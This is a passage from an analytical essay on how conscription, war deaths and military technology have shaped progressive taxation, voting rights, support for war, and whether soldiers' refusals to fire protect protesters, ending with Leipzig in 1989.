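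France partly avoided this dilemma in 1945. Brassac (2026), in *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment*, describes a one-time levy of up to 20 percent on people's wealth and up to 100 percent on what they had gained during the war, and judges it fairly successful. A tax on existing fortunes discourages new investment less than a permanently high income tax, as long as people believe the government will not repeat it. The levy is also a clear case of compensation that does not depend on conscription, because it taxed wartime gains.

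Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, argue that conscription makes the poor demand higher taxes on the rich, while the rich want lower taxes because they expect the war to destroy some of their wealth. Using data on up to 18 countries, they conclude that mass war raises taxes on the rich only where elites lack the economic resources to prevent it. Prussia's landowners similarly blocked equal suffrage in 1918, though they used votes in parliament rather than economic resources.

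This is hard to reconcile with Haffert's result. Destruction should lead to higher taxes by leaving the rich with fewer resources to resist, but Haffert finds smaller increases. Scheve and Stasavage had already rejected the idea that war raised taxes on the rich by weakening them, because Britain and the United States lost relatively little property and raised taxes at least as much as France did. Still, Dorr and Shin's point matters for any future war, since a good argument for taxing the rich is of little use if the rich can block the law.

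### War deaths and votes in British constituencies

National tax rates cannot easily separate fairness from debt, because a country that loses many soldiers also tends to borrow a great deal. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, shows with a simple model that debt alone can push up taxes on the rich. Two parties that care only about winning choose one tax rate for the poor and one for the wealthy, which together must cover the debt. Each party sets the rates so that

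φₚ × *h*ₚ / *y*ₚ = φ_w × *h*_w / *y*_w.

Here *p* and *w* stand for the poor and the wealthy, *y* is a person's income, *h* is how much a slightly higher tax rate would hurt that person, and φ is how readily people in that class change their vote when a tax hurts them. Each side of the equation is the number of votes a party loses for each extra pound it raises. One percentage point of tax raises fifty times as much from a man with £10,000 a year as from one with £200, but puts only one vote at risk in either case. If the income gap is wide enough, parties will therefore put most of the burden of any new debt on the wealthy, even if nobody cares about fairness.

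War deaths enter the model through φₚ. Tchaouchev assumes these deaths make working-class voters more united and more sensitive to taxes, so parties move more of the tax burden to the rich. Debt and deaths thus have the same effect on national tax rates. But every constituency shares the same national debt, whereas some lost many more men than others.

Tchaouchev measured these losses using the records of 839,626 British war dead. Many records say where the soldier's family lived, and Tchaouchev used a language model to extract the addresses. This placed 358,690 of the dead in England and Wales, about 60 to 70 percent of the two countries' losses. Tchaouchev divided the number of dead in each of 509 constituencies by an estimate of how many local men the army could have conscripted. The median constituency lost 6.3 percent of these men, and the share ranged from 1.3 percent in Southwark North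 to 26.5 percent in Sheffield Central.

In the elections from 1918 to 1935, Labour and other left-wing candidates won about 0.47 percentage points more of the vote for each additional point in a constituency's death rate. Other versions of the model give estimates between 0.38 and 0.51. The effect was largest in 1923, before Labour formed its first government, and was not statistically significant in 1924 or 1931. In a simulation, raising the death rate everywhere by 3 points, a typical difference between constituencies, gives the left 91 more seats over the seven elections. This is between 2 and 3 percent of about 3,560 contests, enough to matter in a close election.

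The death rate is a rough measure. Tchaouchev had to estimate the number of conscripts from the 1911 census because a German bomb had destroyed most of the army's service records in 1940. The dead include volunteers, so the results are not specific to conscription. The estimate of conscripts leaves out men in protected jobs such as coal mining and steelmaking, which inflates the death rate in the kind of industrial town where Labour was strong and may help to explain the extreme figure for Sheffield. Tchaouchev allows for the share of manual workers and compares constituencies within the same county, which should remove some of this bias. But left-wing parties contested only 62 seats in 1910, so it is hard to check whether the places with the most deaths were already moving left before the war.

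Tchaouchev also collected 424 votes in Parliament on taxes and counted how often each MP supported the more progressive side. MPs did so 4.7 times a year on average, and 0.06 times more if their constituency's death rate was one point higher. Among Conservatives, the average was 0.67 and the effect was 0.03. At that rate, a Conservative in a constituency with 3 points more deaths would cast one extra vote for progressive taxation about every eleven years. Estimates for Labour and Liberal MPs are too imprecise to show an effect. The effect is clear only for votes on wealth taxes, such as death duties and the tax on excess war profits, and not for votes on income tax.

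These numbers are tiny, but party discipline was strict, so any influence of the war dead on tax policy would have worked mostly through party leaders. There is direct evidence that the leaders were worried. The Conservative Austen Chamberlain, who was responsible for the 1920 budget, kept the excess profits tax despite protests from his own party. He said that if Conservative MPs refused his taxes, "they will get them and a Capital Levy from someone else", meaning a Labour government. Labour had campaigned for a capital levy, a one-time tax on wealth. Winston Churchill warned that without some tax on war fortunes, people would say that the rich controlled the government.

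Tchaouchev accepts that this evidence doesn't rule out fiscal need and thinks both causes probably contributed. Labour's voters may have wanted many things besides higher taxes on the rich. In the study, places with more deaths leaned further left, and their MPs were slightly more willing to tax wealth.

### Italy, Germany and survey experiments

Acemoglu and three colleagues found in 2022 that Italian towns with more war deaths gave more support in 1919 to the Socialists, who wanted redistribution. They attribute this partly to the Socialists having been the main party that opposed the war, so grieving voters could have backed them without having any view about taxes. They also found that the Socialist surge frightened voters on the centre and right, which a few years later helped the Fascists, who destroyed the Socialist party.

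In Germany the deaths helped the nationalist right more directly. De Juan and colleagues (2024) used records of about 7.5 million German soldiers killed or wounded in the war. They compared counties by the share of these casualties who died, which depended heavily on events at the front. In counties where this share was above the median, nationalist parties, including the Nazis, won 2.6 percentage points more of the vote between the wars. De Juan and colleagues think that loss made civilians identify more strongly with the nation.

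These results are consistent with Tchaouchev's, but they make it risky to generalize from Britain. Bereaved voters seem to have wanted recognition of what they had lost, and political parties influenced whether this meant taxing the rich or restoring national honour. A government can respond to demands for national honour without giving ordinary people any economic concessions.

Survey experiments can test the compensatory argument without a war. The researcher gives some randomly chosen respondents an example of the state favouring the rich, then asks everyone how heavily the rich should be taxed. Tchaouchev cites three recent studies: one of four countries by Mariana Alvarado (2024), one on Covid-19 in Britain by Alvarado, Scheve, Stasavage and Pablo Querubin (2025), and one on war and redistribution by Alexei Zakharov and Philipp Chapkovski (2025). According to Tchaouchev, people in such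 experiments support progressive taxation more after seeing examples of policy that benefited the wealthy.

The respondents have no service to withhold and nobody to threaten, so bargaining power cannot explain their answers. The experiments are therefore the best evidence that beliefs about fairness can have an effect of their own, but they do not show that the effect is large enough to change a law. Most of them also took place outside wartime, as Tchaouchev points out. And respondents give up nothing by stating an opinion in a survey, whereas politicians in 1920 had to decide whether angry voters would actually switch parties.

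### How much of the tax claim survives

Countries that mobilized for the world wars raised taxes on the rich much more than countries that stayed out, and universal male suffrage alone had no similar effect. No rival explanation has overturned this finding, although the evidence comes from only two wars. Fear of a ruined economy and resistance from a strong elite could limit the increase.

It is less certain that governments taxed the rich out of fairness. Debt was probably just as important, and the British evidence for a separate effect of sacrifice is consistent but small. The idea that soldiers won these taxes by threatening not to fight has the weakest support. British politicians who feared the working class in 1920 mainly feared its votes, and by then they no longer needed it to fight. Ordinary people got taxes on the rich largely because they could already vote, and the war gave them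 an unusually persuasive argument for those taxes.

Scheve and Stasavage don't expect war to lead to heavy taxes on the rich again, because cruise missiles and drones have made mass armies unnecessary. But a war fought by machines would still leave governments in debt and bring large profits to the companies that supply it. Britain began taxing excess war profits in 1915, before it introduced conscription.

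## What happened after mass armies were disbanded

Rich democracies already need far fewer soldiers than they once did. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, the United States stopped drafting men in 1973, and most of western Europe followed after the Cold War. If governments respected ordinary people's rights mainly because they needed soldiers, those rights should have weakened since then. The shift away from mass armies is the closest past parallel to automated armies, but it is imperfect because these countries still rely on human soldiers and police.

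### Railways and missiles

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that technology made the mass army possible and later made it less useful. Before railways, an army had to carry its food or take it from the land it marched through, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Trains removed that limit, and the telegraph let generals command armies of that size. A century later, lasers, satellites and guided missiles let governments hit distant targets precisely without moving large numbers of troops within range.

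To test this, they recorded the size of the armed forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The averages below are for years when the countries were at war.

| Century | Average size of forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

They then compared each country's forces before and after three dates. After 1859, when France first made serious military use of railways, wartime forces were about 2 million larger on average, and the share of the population in uniform was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, their date for the modern cruise missile, the share fell by 2 percentage points, back to roughly its level before the railways. The French Revolution of 1789, which many scholars credit with creating the mass army, made no detectable difference across the thirteen countries.

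Even in France its effect was modest. The revolutionary army of 1794 had about 732,000 men, twice the previous peak in 1747 but only 2.7 percent of the population. Napoleon later let wealthy men pay someone else to serve in their place. By 1918 the French forces were 6.6 times as large as Napoleon's in 1812 and included more than 15 percent of the population. If mass armies in this sense arrived only after 1859, they cannot explain why people won the vote before then, as many British men did in 1832.

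The evidence about railways is much stronger than the evidence about missiles. Between the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War, the British army grew by 1,231 percent, while the navy, which had less use for trains, grew by a little over 150 percent. The missile result is much the same when Onorato and colleagues replace cruise missiles with nuclear weapons, and it disappears when they leave out the two world wars. They also found no clear link between acquiring cruise missiles and giving up conscription.

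Great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and none that needed an army of millions. Governments may therefore have shrunk their armies because of precision weapons, because nuclear weapons deterred large wars, or because they no longer faced an enemy that justified the expense. The cause affects how closely this period compares with automation, because a government that needs fewer soldiers when it feels safe may need them again, and so has more reason to stay on good terms with them than one that has replaced them with machines.

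### What ordinary people lost

Citizens kept the vote after conscription ended. *Volunteer Militaries, The Draft, and Support for War* (Warren, 2010) lists Belgium, the Czech Republic, France, Hungary, Italy, Portugal and Spain among the countries that had recently abolished conscription, and none of them has since taken the vote away from a class of citizens. Democracy did decline in Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's governments weakened the courts and rewrote the electoral rules after 2010. But it also declined in those years in Turkey, which still has conscription.

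Social spending held up too. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, government spending on pensions, health care and other benefits rose from about 15 percent of national output in 1980 to about 21 percent in the early 2020s. These totals overstate how generous governments have remained, because much of the increase comes from ageing populations and many governments made unemployment benefits harder to get.

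Top tax rates, which had risen steeply during the world wars, fell a long way. If governments cut them because they no longer needed soldiers, the cuts should have come after conscription ended.

| Country | Conscription ended | Top income tax rate at that time | Largest cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1960 | 89% | 83% to 60% in 1979, then to 40% in 1988 |
| United States | 1973 | 70% | 70% to 50% in 1982, then to 28% by 1988 |
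| Sweden | 2010 (revived in 2017) | 57% | Over 80% to about 50% between the early 1980s and 1991 |
| Germany | 2011 | 45% | 56% to 42% between 1990 and 2005 |

Cuts in top income tax rates do not closely match the end of conscription. Britain kept its very high rates for nearly two decades after the last call-up, while Sweden and Germany made their largest cuts while they were still conscripting young men. The United States fits best, but it had already cut its top rate to 70 percent in the mid-1960s, when the draft was still in force.

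A looser version of the idea is harder to dismiss. Nuclear weapons may have convinced politicians, even in countries that kept conscription, that they would never again have to mobilize millions of people. Or the compensatory argument may have faded with the wars, as Scheve and Stasavage think. Both ideas fit the slow decline that happened in many countries at once, but so do the main rival explanations.

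Another possible explanation for the cuts in top income tax rates is capital mobility, meaning how easily owners can move their money abroad to avoid tax. Britain abolished its controls on moving money out of the country in 1979, the year of its first big cut, and Sweden abolished its controls in 1989, two years before its tax reform. But the United States cut its rates in the mid-1960s, while its government was trying to discourage investment abroad. Top income tax rates also apply to salaries, and it is harder for a surgeon to move to another country than to move a bank deposit there.

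Ideology probably mattered at least as much. After the inflation and slow growth of the 1970s, many economists and politicians came to believe that very high tax rates discouraged work and investment and encouraged avoidance. This explains why left-wing parties cut them too. New Zealand's Labour government, for example, halved the top rate from 66 to 33 percent between 1986 and 1988. Changed beliefs and freer movement of capital account for the timing better than the end of the need for mass armies does. The end of that need may still have made the cuts easier by removing the most persuasive argument for high taxes.

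### Why the vote outlasted the draft

Americans aged 18 to 20 won the vote partly because of the draft and kept it when the draft ended. Congress lowered the draft age to 18 in 1942, and campaigners soon adopted the slogan "old enough to fight, old enough to vote". Georgia was the only state to lower its voting age during World War II. In 1970, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed a law lowering the voting age from 21 to 18, but the Supreme Court ruled that it could do so only for federal elections. States faced the expense of keeping two lists of voters, and by July 1971 enough of them had ratified a constitutional amendment that set the age at 18 for all elections. The draft ended in 1973, and no serious movement to raise the voting age followed.

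The American draft gave campaigners for a lower voting age a good argument, but that argument took 29 years to succeed. Britain lowered its voting age to 18 in 1969, nine years after its last call-up, so a draft was not necessary for the change. The American amendment also gave the vote to young women, whom the government had never drafted.

People can keep a right after losing the leverage that won it, because the right changes who holds power. Prussian members of parliament blocked equal suffrage out of self-interest. Where everyone already has the vote, the same self-interest leads members to protect it, because they owe their seats to the people who would lose it. Courts can also protect the vote. In 2006 the Australian parliament took it away from all serving prisoners, and the next year the High Court struck the law down. Once people are used to thinking of the vote as every adult's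 right, a government that withdraws it also risks protests, strikes and losing the loyalty of its own officials.

High tax rates have none of this protection. A legislature can change them in an ordinary budget, no court will defend a 70 percent rate, and most voters do not directly notice when the richest pay less. Pensions have far more defenders, because tens of millions of people would notice a cut in their next payment. Wartime institutions can also outlast wartime rates. Kreps and Rao (2021), in *The Modern State*, describe how the offices the American government built to collect war taxes stayed in place in peacetime. Later governments could therefore collect far more than before 1914, even at lower top rates.

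These defences work less well for a minority that the majority is willing to exclude, as Black Southerners found after federal troops left. The Australian prisoners were also an unpopular minority, but they had a court that the government obeyed. A government with automated police would have less to fear from disobeying a court.

A few decades of stability is also weak evidence about a permanent change. Suppose twenty democracies have each gone thirty years without conscription, and none has withdrawn the vote. By a standard rule of thumb, the true risk over those 600 country-years could still be as high as 3 divided by 600, or 0.5 percent a year. At that rate, a country's citizens would have about a 39 percent chance of losing the vote within a century. Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it treats the countries as independent. Most of them are rich, and many are allies under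 American protection, so a single shock could affect them all.

### What the draft did to citizens' control over war

Conscription also gives citizens a strong reason to care which wars their government fights. The best evidence on how they respond comes from the American draft lottery. On 1 December 1969, officials drew birth dates at random to decide the order in which the army would call up young men. Men with the first 195 of the 366 dates ended up liable for call-up. Because chance set the order, researchers can compare them with men who were not liable but were otherwise similar.

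*Caught in the Draft* (Erikson and Stoker, 2011) used a survey that interviewed high school seniors in 1965, before the draft lottery, and again in 1973. By then, men whose low lottery numbers exposed them to the draft had become more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than men with safe numbers. A man's number predicted his politics better than the party he had supported as a teenager did. Republicans with low numbers left their party unusually often, and Pacific Standard's *For Some Boomers, Political Affiliation A Matter of Chance* reports that this was still visible in 1997, when most of the men were about 50. Military service did not explain the change, so the threat of being drafted seems to have been enough.

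The study covered only 260 men, and the effects appeared only among those who had been planning to go to college. Other studies of the lottery, listed in the supplement to *The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites' Racial Attitudes* (Green and Hyman-Metzger, 2024), had mixed results. Among 493 students at three Illinois universities, men with low lottery numbers were more likely to favour a rapid withdrawal from Vietnam. At Northwestern University, men with low numbers were no more likely to sign an anti-war petition. Donald Green and two colleagues surveyed 675 men in 2014 and 2016 and found no lasting effect on their party, attitudes or turnout. The threat of being drafted probably changed some men's politics at the time, but it is much less certain that the change lasted.

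The draft lottery also affected whether parents voted. Davenport (2014), in *Evidence from the Vietnam War era draft*, collected voting records from 167 small towns in New Hampshire. Among registered voters, parents whose sons had drawn numbers at risk of being called were over four percentage points more likely to vote in the 1972 presidential election than parents whose sons had drawn safe numbers. In towns that had already lost someone in the war, the difference was seven to nine points.

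Members of Congress responded to the same fear. *No Kin In The Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017) compared legislators with draft-age sons to legislators with daughters of the same age, during the twentieth-century wars America fought with conscripts. Those with sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, and their support recovered once their sons were too old to be drafted. But these legislators were protecting their own families, which they could do by opposing the draft without opposing the war.

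*Drafting Support for War* (Horowitz and Levendusky, 2011) reports a survey experiment on how an army's recruitment method affects Americans' judgment of whether a war is worth fighting. Conscription lowered support for war, and the result held up in several settings. The effect came mainly from self-interest, as in the lottery studies. A similar study by Kriner and Shen, summarized in Peace Science Digest's *Military Draft, Inequality, and War Support*, also found that a draft reduced support, more among Democrats than among Republicans.

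### Public opinion and actual wars

Margulies's study of 177 states between 1816 and 2011 nevertheless found no sign that conscription makes a country less likely to start an armed dispute. The study's model estimates that the United States had a 22 percent chance of starting at least one dispute involving force in 2011, a category that includes clashes and seizures as well as wars. With conscription the chance would have been 24.5 percent, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. Countries with conscription may have faced more dangerous neighbours, which would hide a restraining effect, but Margulies found no such effect among democracies either.

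A likely reason is that most drafts put few people at risk. Margulies reports that Denmark was conscripting only about 6.5 percent of the men in each age group, and that more than 57 percent of eligible American men legally avoided service during the Vietnam War. Governments can also shield the voters they need most. Atkinson and colleagues found that before the draft lottery, counties with uncompetitive elections had death rates in Vietnam 32 percent higher than counties with competitive ones. After the lottery ended local discretion over whom to draft, the gap closed and total casualties fell sharply.

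Warren shows with a simple model that a draft can even increase support for war. Suppose a war needs 1 percent of citizens to fight, and attracting enough volunteers takes a wage of $50,000. Each citizen then pays $500 in tax. Someone who values the war at $200 would oppose it with a volunteer army, but support it under a draft if someone else had to go. Someone who values it at $1,000 but would need $60,000 to fight would support it with a volunteer army, but oppose it if they were drafted. Whether a draft or a volunteer army makes war more popular depends on how many people of each kind there are.

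Warren's model does not include machines, but they are easy to add. If machines did all the fighting, nobody would oppose a war for fear of being drafted. Citizens would weigh the war's benefits mainly against their share of its financial cost, and governments can postpone that cost too.

### Wars on credit

Kreps and Rao argue that American governments have been doing this for half a century. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, 70 percent of Americans told pollsters they would pay more tax to fund the military. Support collapsed as the war dragged on without a clear goal. During the Vietnam War, Lyndon Johnson spent years putting off a request for a war tax, because a debate in Congress about the cost would have endangered his social programmes. He got a 10 percent surcharge in 1968, and no president has imposed a war tax since. When three Democrats in Congress proposed one in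 2009 to pay for more troops in Afghanistan, both parties' leaders refused to support it.

Adam Smith warned in the eighteenth century that people far from the fighting enjoyed reading about their country's victories in the newspapers and were often sorry when peace ended the entertainment. He wanted governments to pay for wars with taxes so that the public would have a reason to want peace.

Kreps and Rao think the lack of war taxes helps to explain why the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq lasted so long. Two wars are not much evidence, and guerrilla wars are hard to end however a government pays for them. America also fought both with volunteers, so the effect of borrowing is difficult to separate from the effect of having no draft. In *Domestic Institutions and Wartime Casualties* (2011), Horowitz, Simpson and Stam found that volunteer armies also suffer far fewer casualties than conscript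 armies, which spares soldiers but gives the public less reason to object to a war.

If money would be voters' main reason to restrain a government that fights with machines, the way it pays for those machines affects how much control voters have over it. A war tax would preserve some of the scrutiny that conscription used to bring, and unlike conscription, it does not depend on the army needing people.

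### Conscription returns to Europe

Russia's invasion of Ukraine has led several European governments to bring back or extend conscription, as armies in the war still need large numbers of men despite their drones. Lithuania and Sweden had already restored it in 2015 and 2017, after Russia seized Crimea. Latvia followed in 2023. The most recent changes show what governments offer today when they want more soldiers.

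| Country | What changed | What recruits get |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | From 2026, men turning 18 must answer a questionnaire about serving, and later have a medical examination. Service itself is voluntary unless parliament votes again. | About €2,600 a month before tax, and help with the cost of a driving licence |
| Denmark | From July 2025, women turning 18 are liable for the draft on the same terms as men. Service lengthens from four months to eleven. | Pay and allowances |
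| Croatia | From 2026, two months of compulsory training for young men, after a break of 18 years | About €1,100 a month, and preference for some public jobs |

France and Belgium instead chose new forms of paid voluntary service. None of these governments offered political rights in return, and few were left to offer. Danish women became liable for the draft 110 years after they won the vote. This reverses the old exchange of service for rights, since governments now ask people who already have full rights to serve, on the grounds that citizens owe it to a democracy they share.

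Governments now mostly offer recruits money instead of rights, as one would expect when they want fairly few people and can afford to pay them. Croatia trains several thousand men a year, and Germany hopes good pay will mean it doesn't have to compel anyone to serve. Their recruits have much less leverage than the millions governments needed in 1916. Pupils in dozens of German cities skipped school in protest on the day parliament passed its military service law in December 2025, but the law took effect the following month.

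Governments have also not revived the argument that the rich should pay more because the young must serve. In March 2025 Germany amended its constitution so that it could borrow more for defence. Denmark abolished a public holiday to help fund its armed forces, so ordinary employees had to work more. It also introduced an extra tax on very high incomes in 2026, but as part of a general tax reform agreed in 2023. In 2020, two years after its new conscripts began to serve, Sweden abolished a 5 percent surcharge on high earners that Swedes called the *värnskatt*, or defence tax.

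## Evidence on repression, weapons and soldiers who refuse orders

Repressing a population takes far fewer people than fighting a world war, but the government must be able to rely on them. Soldiers and police officers facing a crowd can refuse to fire, even in countries that have never had a mass army or a free election. Some researchers have measured how better weapons change an autocracy's chances of becoming democratic. Others have counted how often security forces change sides during uprisings, and how those uprisings end.

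### Better-armed autocracies

In the largest study of weapons, *Jumping the Gun* (2023), the Copenhagen political scientist Jacob Gerner Hariri and economist Asger Mose Wingender traced the spread of 29 military technologies through all independent countries between 1820 and 2010. They scored each country by roughly the number of these technologies it had acquired. Weapons became far more powerful over this period. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*, a skilled soldier in the early nineteenth century could fire a flintlock musket two or three times a minute and hit a target at 75 metres at best. During the Arab Spring, the Syrian government used combat helicopters against protesters.

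Richer countries tend to have better weapons and are also more likely to become democratic, so a fair comparison has to hold income constant. Hariri and Wingender report in *The Perils of Modern Arms* that, at a given income per head, autocracies with better weapons than the median were half as likely to democratize as the rest. The University of Copenhagen says the best-armed autocracies were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to democratize each year than the worst-armed. At hypothetical annual rates of 0.7 percent for the best-armed and 2 percent for the worst-armed, about 19 percent of the best-armed and 45 percent of the worst-armed would have become democracies after thirty years.

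Hariri and Wingender think this helps to explain why other regions did not follow western Europe to democracy. In western Europe, the firms that made modern weapons grew out of the same industries that created a middle class and a working class able to demand rights. Elsewhere, rulers could buy the weapons long before their societies had changed like this. *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, a Journal of Politics summary of their later work, calls this a "coercive imbalance". Using data since 1850, they find that it leads to less democracy, more repression and more corrupt officials.

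Tanks and aircraft make crowds easier to defeat and reduce a ruler's need for conscripts. Either effect could explain a lower rate of democratization, and Hariri and Wingender believe that both mattered. They have more specific evidence on protest. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) compares what happened after popular resistance began in autocracies with better and worse weapons than the median. In the worse-armed countries, the chance of democratization was 15 percentage points higher a year after the resistance began, and it stayed higher for several years. Resistance made no clear difference in the better-armed countries.

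Better weapons protected rulers from every kind of overthrow except a military coup. This makes sense because the people who carry out a coup already control the weapons. A ruler who depends less on the public may therefore still depend heavily on officers.

More soldiers don't seem to help the public either. Hariri and Wingender cite a 2012 study in which Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo found that autocracies with more military personnel per inhabitant were less likely to become democratic. Andreski expected a high military participation ratio to make societies more equal, but an autocracy can also use a large army to repress people.

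### Whether the weapons are the cause

Rulers who expect trouble have a reason to buy weapons, so weapons might be a sign of repression rather than a cause. Hariri and Wingender therefore used an instrument, something that changes how well armed a country is but should not affect its politics in any other way. Their instrument was the adoption of weapons by other countries, weighted by distance so that a country 500 kilometres away counts twice as much as one 1,000 kilometres away. When nearby states buy machine guns, a government tends to buy them too, whether or not it faces unrest at home. If governments that armed for this reason also democratized less, the weapons are probably responsible.

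The first half of this argument is sound. In Hariri and Wingender's data, countries adopted a weapon about three to seven years sooner if a neighbour had adopted it early, depending on which other factors the analysis controls for. The second half is harder to defend, because neighbours influence each other in many ways. If better weapons keep a country's neighbours autocratic, and democracy tends to spread across borders, as it did in eastern Europe in 1989, then those weapons could hold back democracy in that country even if its own ruler buys none. The study would then overestimate the effect of a ruler's own arsenal.

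Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, reran the analysis with the original data and code. They gave recently adopted weapons more weight than old ones, so that a weapon adopted in 1999 counted a hundred times as much in 2000 as one adopted in 1900. The estimates barely changed, though some became less statistically significant. They also repeated the analysis leaving out one country, one decade or one world region at a time, and found that the results didn't depend on any single one.

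Their test of the instrument was less reassuring. Hariri and Wingender had presented evidence that the instrument was unrelated to income, trade, wars and smaller military disputes, as it should be if it affects democracy only through weapons. Sen and colleagues shuffled the instrument at random a thousand times and counted how often chance alone produced a link as strong as the real one. This never happened for trade or military disputes, and it happened once for income and 21 times for wars. So the instrument may be related to all four. However, the test was a shortcut for a more thorough version that would have taken about ten days of computing. Shuffling a finished instrument destroys the similarity between nearby countries and successive years, which can make a coincidence look significant.

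The link between weapons and the survival of autocracies is therefore solid, and a causal effect is likely, but its size is uncertain. In the updated data, less well-armed autocracies democratized twice as often as better-armed ones from 1816 onwards, but most of the difference arose before the Second World War and after 1989. During the Cold War, other factors, perhaps including superpower support, seem to have mattered more.

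The index also covers only part of what a modern police state uses. It counts only equipment designed to kill, so it leaves out radar, personnel carriers, cameras, tear gas and informers. It records whether a government has a weapon but not how many. The published version of the dataset, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), tracks 31 technologies, including armed drones, but most countries with these drones acquired them too recently to judge their effect on democracy.

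### When security forces change sides

A ruler's weapons are useless if nobody will fire them. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, examines 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. The article counts a defection only when there was a large-scale failure to carry out orders, not when a few men deserted. Such defections occurred in about 52 percent of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 percent of successful violent ones.

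They also report that defections made nonviolent campaigns forty-six times more likely to succeed, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. It comes from a model with only 94 cases, and such ratios can become very large when nearly all the campaigns with defections succeed. Out of 100 nonviolent campaigns, about 53 succeeded, about 25 of them without defections. Even if no failed campaign had any defections, campaigns without them succeeded at least 35 percent of the time, so defections could at most have roughly tripled the probability of success.

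The figures also show that many rulers fell while their soldiers were still obeying orders. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civil servants and other civilians may have been decisive in many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe. A government is in trouble when its tax collectors, railway workers and broadcasters stop work, even if every soldier is loyal. Replacing the soldiers with machines would not get those civilians back to work.

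The more serious difficulty is that soldiers may defect because they can see that the regime is already failing, and they may not want to have shot demonstrators for a government that is about to fall. Suppose there are 100 uprisings, in which 40 governments are certain to fall and 60 are certain to survive. Soldiers recognize that the government will fall in 30 of the 40 cases and change sides. A researcher would find that all 30 uprisings with defections succeeded, compared with only 10 of the other 70, or 14 percent. Defections would appear to make success seven times as likely, even though they had no effect on the outcomes.

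Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that they cannot establish causes, because their data do not show the order of events. They also note that their list probably leaves out campaigns that governments crushed at the start. Security forces are most likely to have obeyed in those campaigns, so leaving them out makes it hard to know how often obedience is enough to defeat a campaign.

Chenoweth (2020) answers the related objection that peaceful movements win only against weak governments. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* says that nonviolent campaigns still do much better than violent ones after allowing for regime type, military capacity and repression. Observers also tend to call a regime weak only after it has fallen. Both points are fair, but they concern the choice between peaceful and violent methods and do not show whether defecting soldiers bring a government down or merely abandon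 one that would have fallen anyway.

Even if soldiers mostly defect from failing governments, replacing them with machines could still save some of those governments. A ruler is often failing partly because his generals doubt that the troops will shoot. If the troops were certain to shoot, he might withstand the same crowd. The imaginary example assumes that these 40 governments are doomed whatever the soldiers do, but nobody knows how many real governments were doomed in that way.

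### Fewer successes since the 1990s

Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful. Chenoweth puts their success rate at 65 percent in the 1990s and below 34 percent since 2010. *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, which presents a revised dataset for 1945 to 2013, dates the start of the decline to 2001. Violent campaigns have done even worse, succeeding 8 percent of the time since 2010.

In 2020 Chenoweth attributed the decline in nonviolent campaigns' success mainly to the movements themselves. Average peak participation had fallen from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent since 2010, and organizers relied too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes. By 2025 Chenoweth was placing more emphasis on the security forces. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports that defections, especially among soldiers and police,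 have become rarer. These explanations overlap, because police officers facing a smaller crowd are less likely to have relatives in it or to think it will win.

Governments have also become slightly more willing to kill. According to Peace Science Digest, 92 percent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 have met some lethal violence, compared with 80 percent between 1900 and 2006. So nearly every government facing such a campaign can find somebody who will shoot, but it may not have enough people who will keep shooting as the crowds grow.

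### Conscripts and the decision to protest

People deciding whether to protest have to guess what soldiers will do, and conscription seems to influence that guess. For *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, Cebul and Grewal (2022) ran an online survey experiment in Algeria during the mass protests of 2019. They reminded some respondents that conscripts make up much of the Algerian army, and those respondents expected less repression and said they were more willing to protest. These respondents still thought officers might want to defend the regime, but expected ordinary soldiers to resist orders to use force against people like themselves.

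Cebul and Grewal then compared countries between 1945 and 2013. Nonviolent campaigns were roughly twice as likely to begin in a given year in countries with conscription, after allowing for other influences on recruitment and protest. Conscription was also associated with larger protests, more defections and more success. These are correlations, and a government's reasons for conscripting young men may also affect how its people protest. The Algerian experiment avoids that problem because people were shown the reminder at random, but it measured what they said they would do, not whether they protested. Ingesson and colleagues' finding that conscription did not prevent coups need not conflict with these results, since a conscript facing a demonstration can see whom he would be shooting.

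If Cebul and Grewal are right, soldiers who might refuse orders protect people long before anyone gives one, because they make joining a protest less frightening. This part of the protection would be the easiest to lose. People who expected machines to obey would have less reason to protest, and a government could benefit from that belief even if its machines worked badly.

### Leipzig and Beijing in 1989

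Events in Leipzig and Beijing in 1989 show how refusing orders can work, and how a determined government can overcome refusals. East Germany and China both had conscription, and each army answered to a ruling communist party.

Protesters in Leipzig had been marching every Monday in growing numbers. For the march on 9 October, the East German authorities assembled thousands of armed men, including riot police, soldiers and part-time militiamen from local factories. Hospitals prepared for casualties. About 70,000 people marched, far more than the authorities had prepared for.

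Refusal had begun in the lower ranks, where some militiamen had already failed to report for duty. It spread to the local elite when three party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur and two other well-known citizens in an appeal for calm, which the city broadcast over its loudspeakers. The decision fell to Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the party in the district. He called Berlin for instructions, and Egon Krenz, the member of the leadership responsible for security, promised to call back. With the crowd approaching and no reply from Krenz, Hackenberg told the forces to pull back and act only in self-defence. Krenz approved this after the danger had passed. The Soviet Union, which had several hundred thousand soldiers in East Germany, kept them in their barracks. The country's leader, Erich Honecker, lost power nine days later.

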